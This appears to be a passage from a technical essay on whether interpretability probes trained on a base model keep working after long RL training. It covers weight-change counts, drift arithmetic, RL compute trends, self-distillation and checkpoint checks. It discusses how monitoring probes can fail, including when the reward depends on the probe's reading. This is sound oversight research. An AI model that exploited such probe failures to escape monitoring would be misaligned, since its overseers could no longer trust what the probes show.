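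Several groups used RLVR to further train a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Two of the resulting models, called ProRL, were trained at length on math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, the first for more than 3,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues counted fewer unchanged weights in the ProRL models than in three of the others.

In the table, the loose count uses the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, and the strict count uses the bfloat16 test from the section on weights.

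| RL run | Unchanged, loose count | Unchanged, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME, 7B, under 400 steps | 77.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, about 8,000 steps | 86.0% | – |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B, math | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder, 1.5B, code | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| ProRL, 1.5B, over 3,000 steps on mixed tasks | – | 38.4% |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B, mixed tasks | – | 36.3% |

*Sparsity Curse* reports figures for DeepScaleR and DeepCoder that are 24 to 25 percentage points higher with the loose count than with the strict one. If the loose count also added 24 points for ProRL, its figure would be about 62%, still well below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 86%.

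Model size could explain much of the remaining gap. Within a family, training tends to leave more of a larger model's weights unchanged. After DPO, 81.4% of the weights were unchanged in the 8B Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70B model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, or experts, so experts that the training problems rarely use may hardly change.

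The learning rate and the optimiser matter too. In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, the share of unchanged weights fell during training with AdamW but barely fell with SGD. ProRL also uses a different range of tasks from DeepScaleR, so longer training may not explain the whole difference between them.

PRIME's run was short, so its plateau is weak evidence about long runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggests that a very large model can train for thousands of steps while most of its stored weights stay the same, but ProRL suggests that a small model trained on varied tasks keeps changing. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that sparsity fell gradually during PPO training in a 1B and a 4B model.

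Further training seems to keep changing many of the same weights. In Zhu and colleagues' own run, the rows and columns with the most changes early on still had the most later, as the total number of changes grew. Zhang and colleagues found that at later checkpoints the largest gradients still fell disproportionately on the weights with the highest Fisher information. Repeatedly changing the same weights limits how many change, but not how far each one moves.

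### Why a short run may not predict a long one

How far a weight moves over a long run depends heavily on whether successive steps point in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 8,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight of 0.01 by 80% of its size, but steps in unrelated directions would move it by only about 0.9%.

RL gradients look like the second case, since the cosine between each gradient and the average of earlier ones was close to zero in the one setup where researchers measured it. But a small consistent component could hide in that result. Suppose 2% of each step always points the same way and the rest is random. After n steps, measured in step lengths, the two parts have moved the weight by about

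consistent part: 0.02 × n  random part: √n

After 400 steps, the consistent part of the movement is 8 and the random part is 20. They are equal at 2,500 steps, and after 10,000 steps the consistent part is 200 and the random part is 100. The cosine between any two steps would be only 0.02² = 0.0004, which is too small to notice.

The consistent part of the RL update is also the part that could harm a probe. In the small GRPO experiment described earlier, the update moved the deep activations about 100 times as much as random noise of the same size. A study that stops after a few hundred steps could therefore miss most of the drift that matters in a run of several thousand.

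Large batches make this more likely, because averaging over more answers reduces noise. Using four times as many answers per step would double the consistent share, which would then overtake the random part in a quarter of the time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model with about a trillion weights, describes batches of up to 12,000 answers.

The training signal from the reward needn't weaken either. A fixed set of problems gives less signal as the model learns to solve them, but Microsoft AI avoids this by training only on problems that the current model solves 10% to 80% of the time. It reports steady gains over many thousands of steps.

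### How much RL do developers use?

The table gives estimates of RL compute from *How far can reasoning models scale?*, a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Model | Operations in RL | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
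| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |

All three models did well on reasoning benchmarks, but DeepSeek-R1 used about 15,000 times as much RL compute as Phi-4-reasoning. The other two models were first trained with SFT on reasoning data that included text from other reasoning models. Benchmark scores therefore don't show how much RL a model went through.

OpenAI has disclosed that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, its first reasoning model, released four months earlier. Epoch AI concludes that this almost certainly refers to the RL stage. It expected that at this pace RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs, above 10²⁶ operations, within about a year, after which its growth would slow to about fourfold a year.

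There are fewer figures for later models. The philosopher Toby Ord found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, which would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. If this inference from performance is right, GPT-5 used about 100 times as much RL compute as o1. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), RL was still a small fraction of training cost at the time of o1 and o3, and there is little public data on RL scaling.

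By 2026, RL had apparently taken more compute than pretraining for at least one model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), a post on a consultancy's website, reports that this happened with Composer 1.5, for which Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, scaled up RL 20-fold. The account is second-hand, but it fits a wider trend. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains in capability to more RL compute.

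RL takes more hardware time than its operation count suggests, because it spends much of that time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at only 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation takes twice as long in RL, so DeepSeek-R1's RL, which used 20% as many operations as pretraining, would take about 40% as much chip time.

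However, more compute doesn't always mean more weight updates. Microsoft AI first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit in stages to 128,000. Answers 16 times as long need far more compute for the same number of updates. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains from RL come largely with longer chains of thought. Some of the growth in RL may therefore affect probes less by changing the weights than by lengthening the text the probes are applied to.

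### The runs that researchers have studied

Most studies of what RL does inside a model use runs at the small end of this range.

| RL run | Length | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles | up to about 160 steps | A probe from before RL |
| Prasad and colleagues' factual corrections | 360 steps | Probes from before RL |
| Miahi and Belilovsky's math runs | 400 steps | Weights |
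| Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' hard math problems | 512 to 2,048 steps | Fit of a linear approximation |
| ProRL | over 3,000 steps | Weights |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 8,000 steps | Weights |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | many thousands of steps | Reasoning text |

The step counts give only a rough ranking, because the amount of training per step can vary. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, each step includes four weight updates, so a run of 320 steps makes 1,280 updates.

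The longer the RL run, the less direct the evidence about whether old probes still work. The two studies that tested old probes after training used the shortest runs, and the longest runs have only counts of changed weights or samples of text. In the Olmo code model, reusing the base model's probe lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points, which shows that RL can already do some damage to probes at the scale of open models.

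The fourth row shows the clearest sign of a change with training length, since the linear approximation began to break down in the longer run. The outputs can change in this way without a concept direction moving, but predicting probe scores from the weight change would also become less reliable.

However, Zhu and colleagues found that the principal directions of the weight matrices rotated very little, even in the long 1.5B run. The test-awareness direction in Olmo 3 also barely moved during RL, but that RL came after SFT and DPO.

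### Long runs include more than RL

A modern RL recipe can differ greatly from a single long run. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI started from a model that had never been trained on reasoning traces and used a learning rate of 0.000001 or slightly less. It trained three specialist models, one for science and math, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety.

During training, the developers used a procedure called self-distillation. They collected answers the model had written during RL, used SFT to train a pre-RL checkpoint on about a million of them, and then continued RL from there. They did this to recover from runs that had become unstable and to move to the model's native chat format. This procedure carries over the text from the earlier RL but not the weight changes.

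The SFT used a learning rate of up to 0.000017, 17 times the RL rate, so it takes far fewer steps to change a stored weight. The training text came from a descendant of the same model, so it may change the weights less than distillation from an unrelated teacher would. But the starting checkpoint hadn't been trained on long reasoning, so the text was probably unlike its earlier training data. Microsoft AI doesn't report how many weights changed.

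Finally, the developers used SFT to combine the three specialists into one model, then applied a light round of RL. For a probe from the base model, the finished model should therefore behave more like the distilled models in earlier sections than like the models trained with RL alone. DeepSeek-R1 also alternated between SFT and RL.

Self-distillation also lets developers transfer the progress of an RL run to a newer base model. If the new base comes from a separate pretraining run, a probe trained on the old base could fail completely, even though users see what looks like one steadily improving model.

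### Changes in the reasoning text

Long RL also changes what the model writes. As Microsoft AI raised the length limit, its models began to mix words from other languages into their reasoning. This coincided with moments when the copy of the model that wrote the text and the copy in training suddenly assigned different probabilities to the same tokens, which made training unstable.

To prevent this, the developers added a reward for English:

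R_lang = max(1 − 0.005 × number of non-English words, 0)

This term has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward. A chain of thought with 20 foreign words therefore loses 0.05, and one with 200 or more loses the full 0.5. Sampling only from the most likely tokens worked about as well against isolated foreign words.

A probe fitted on English prompts may give foreign words unusual scores. If one high-scoring token is enough to flag a text, a few such words could cause a false alarm. A reward that keeps the text in English does not directly constrain the activations, so readable reasoning is weak evidence that a probe still works.

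Microsoft AI also compared reasoning from weak and strong checkpoints. In one competition problem, the weak model guessed values that fit a pattern, while the strong one derived four candidates and rejected the one that broke a condition. On coding tasks, strong checkpoints read more of the code before editing and ran unit tests. The published excerpts from strong checkpoints are still readable English, but they are selected examples, and the comparison covers only text, not features or steering vectors.

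These changes matter for probes that detect concepts in the model's own reasoning. For example, a probe for doubt might have been trained on text in which the model was guessing. After long RL, the model may express doubt mainly when checking its work, so the same score would mean something different even if the direction had not changed.

### Will the tools last or decay?

The best argument that the tools will last comes from distillation, which changed 97% of the stored weights in the 1.5B model, compared with at most 64% in any ProRL run. Yet base-model probes for harmful requests lost at most 0.011 AUC on four larger models that DeepSeek distilled in the same way. Even very long RL might not degrade such a probe more than that. In Du and colleagues' GRPO run, features strengthened mostly in the first 50 steps, which suggests that later steps may have less effect.

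Base-model tools might work less well as RL training grows, because drift in small runs is mostly random, while large runs let its consistent part accumulate. Some modest runs have already moved representations a long way. In the GRPO model that Nabi examined, a concept direction had rotated by about 63°. Developers now add harder problems, larger batches and longer answers, and insert stages of SFT between rounds of RL. A model whose RL used more compute than its pretraining is also harder to think of as a slightly edited base model.

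Whether base-model tools keep working depends mainly on how fast activations drift during RL training. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, the activations of the RL-only models had moved by at most 1.8% of their length. Those of the least-changed distilled models had moved by about 28%, the distance that a cosine of 0.96 implies for two activations of equal length. An RL model would need about 16 times as many steps to drift that far if drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, or about 250 times as many if it grows with the square root. A 16-fold increase is well within reach for developers, but a 250-fold increase would make most runs far longer than any published.

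These estimates assume that the trend continues throughout training, and they don't cover the direction of the drift. A probe's threshold will probably fail before its ranking does, as it did in the logic-puzzle runs. Neither argument applies when the reward depends on the probe's reading, because then we can't assume the probe will keep working.

### What to check at each checkpoint

A developer could tell these possibilities apart by saving checkpoints at step counts that grow by a constant factor, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000, and running the same few hundred texts through each one. The table shows what to expect if the model drifts randomly or steadily in one direction.

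| Measurement | Random wandering | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from the base model after four times as many steps | Doubles | Quadruples |
| Cosine between successive changes in the concept direction | Near 0 | Clearly positive |
| Transferred probe's separation, as a share of the own probe's | Falls slowly | Keeps falling |
| Strength at which the base model's steering vector works | Changes little | Keeps rising or stops working |

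The first row gives the distances that remain after subtracting the average shift. If the distance is 0.05 after 500 steps, then after 2,000 and 8,000 steps it would be 0.10 and 0.20 if it wanders randomly, or 0.20 and 0.80 if it drifts steadily.

The second row compares the change between checkpoints 1 and 2 with the change between checkpoints 2 and 3:

cos(d₂ − d₁, d₃ − d₂)

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the concept directions at the three checkpoints. The direction d₂ appears in both differences with opposite signs, so an error in measuring it pushes the cosine down. If nothing had changed and the differences were all noise, the cosine would be about −0.5. Using separate prompts to compute d₂ for each difference removes this bias.

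The texts should include reasoning from both an early checkpoint and the current one, so that the developer can separate the effect of new weights from the effect of new text, as in the previous section's four-way comparison.

A developer should also run these checks immediately before and after every stage of SFT, every merger of specialist models and every change of base model. If the developer compared only the first and last models, a sudden loss at one of these points would look like gradual decay and be wrongly attributed to RL.
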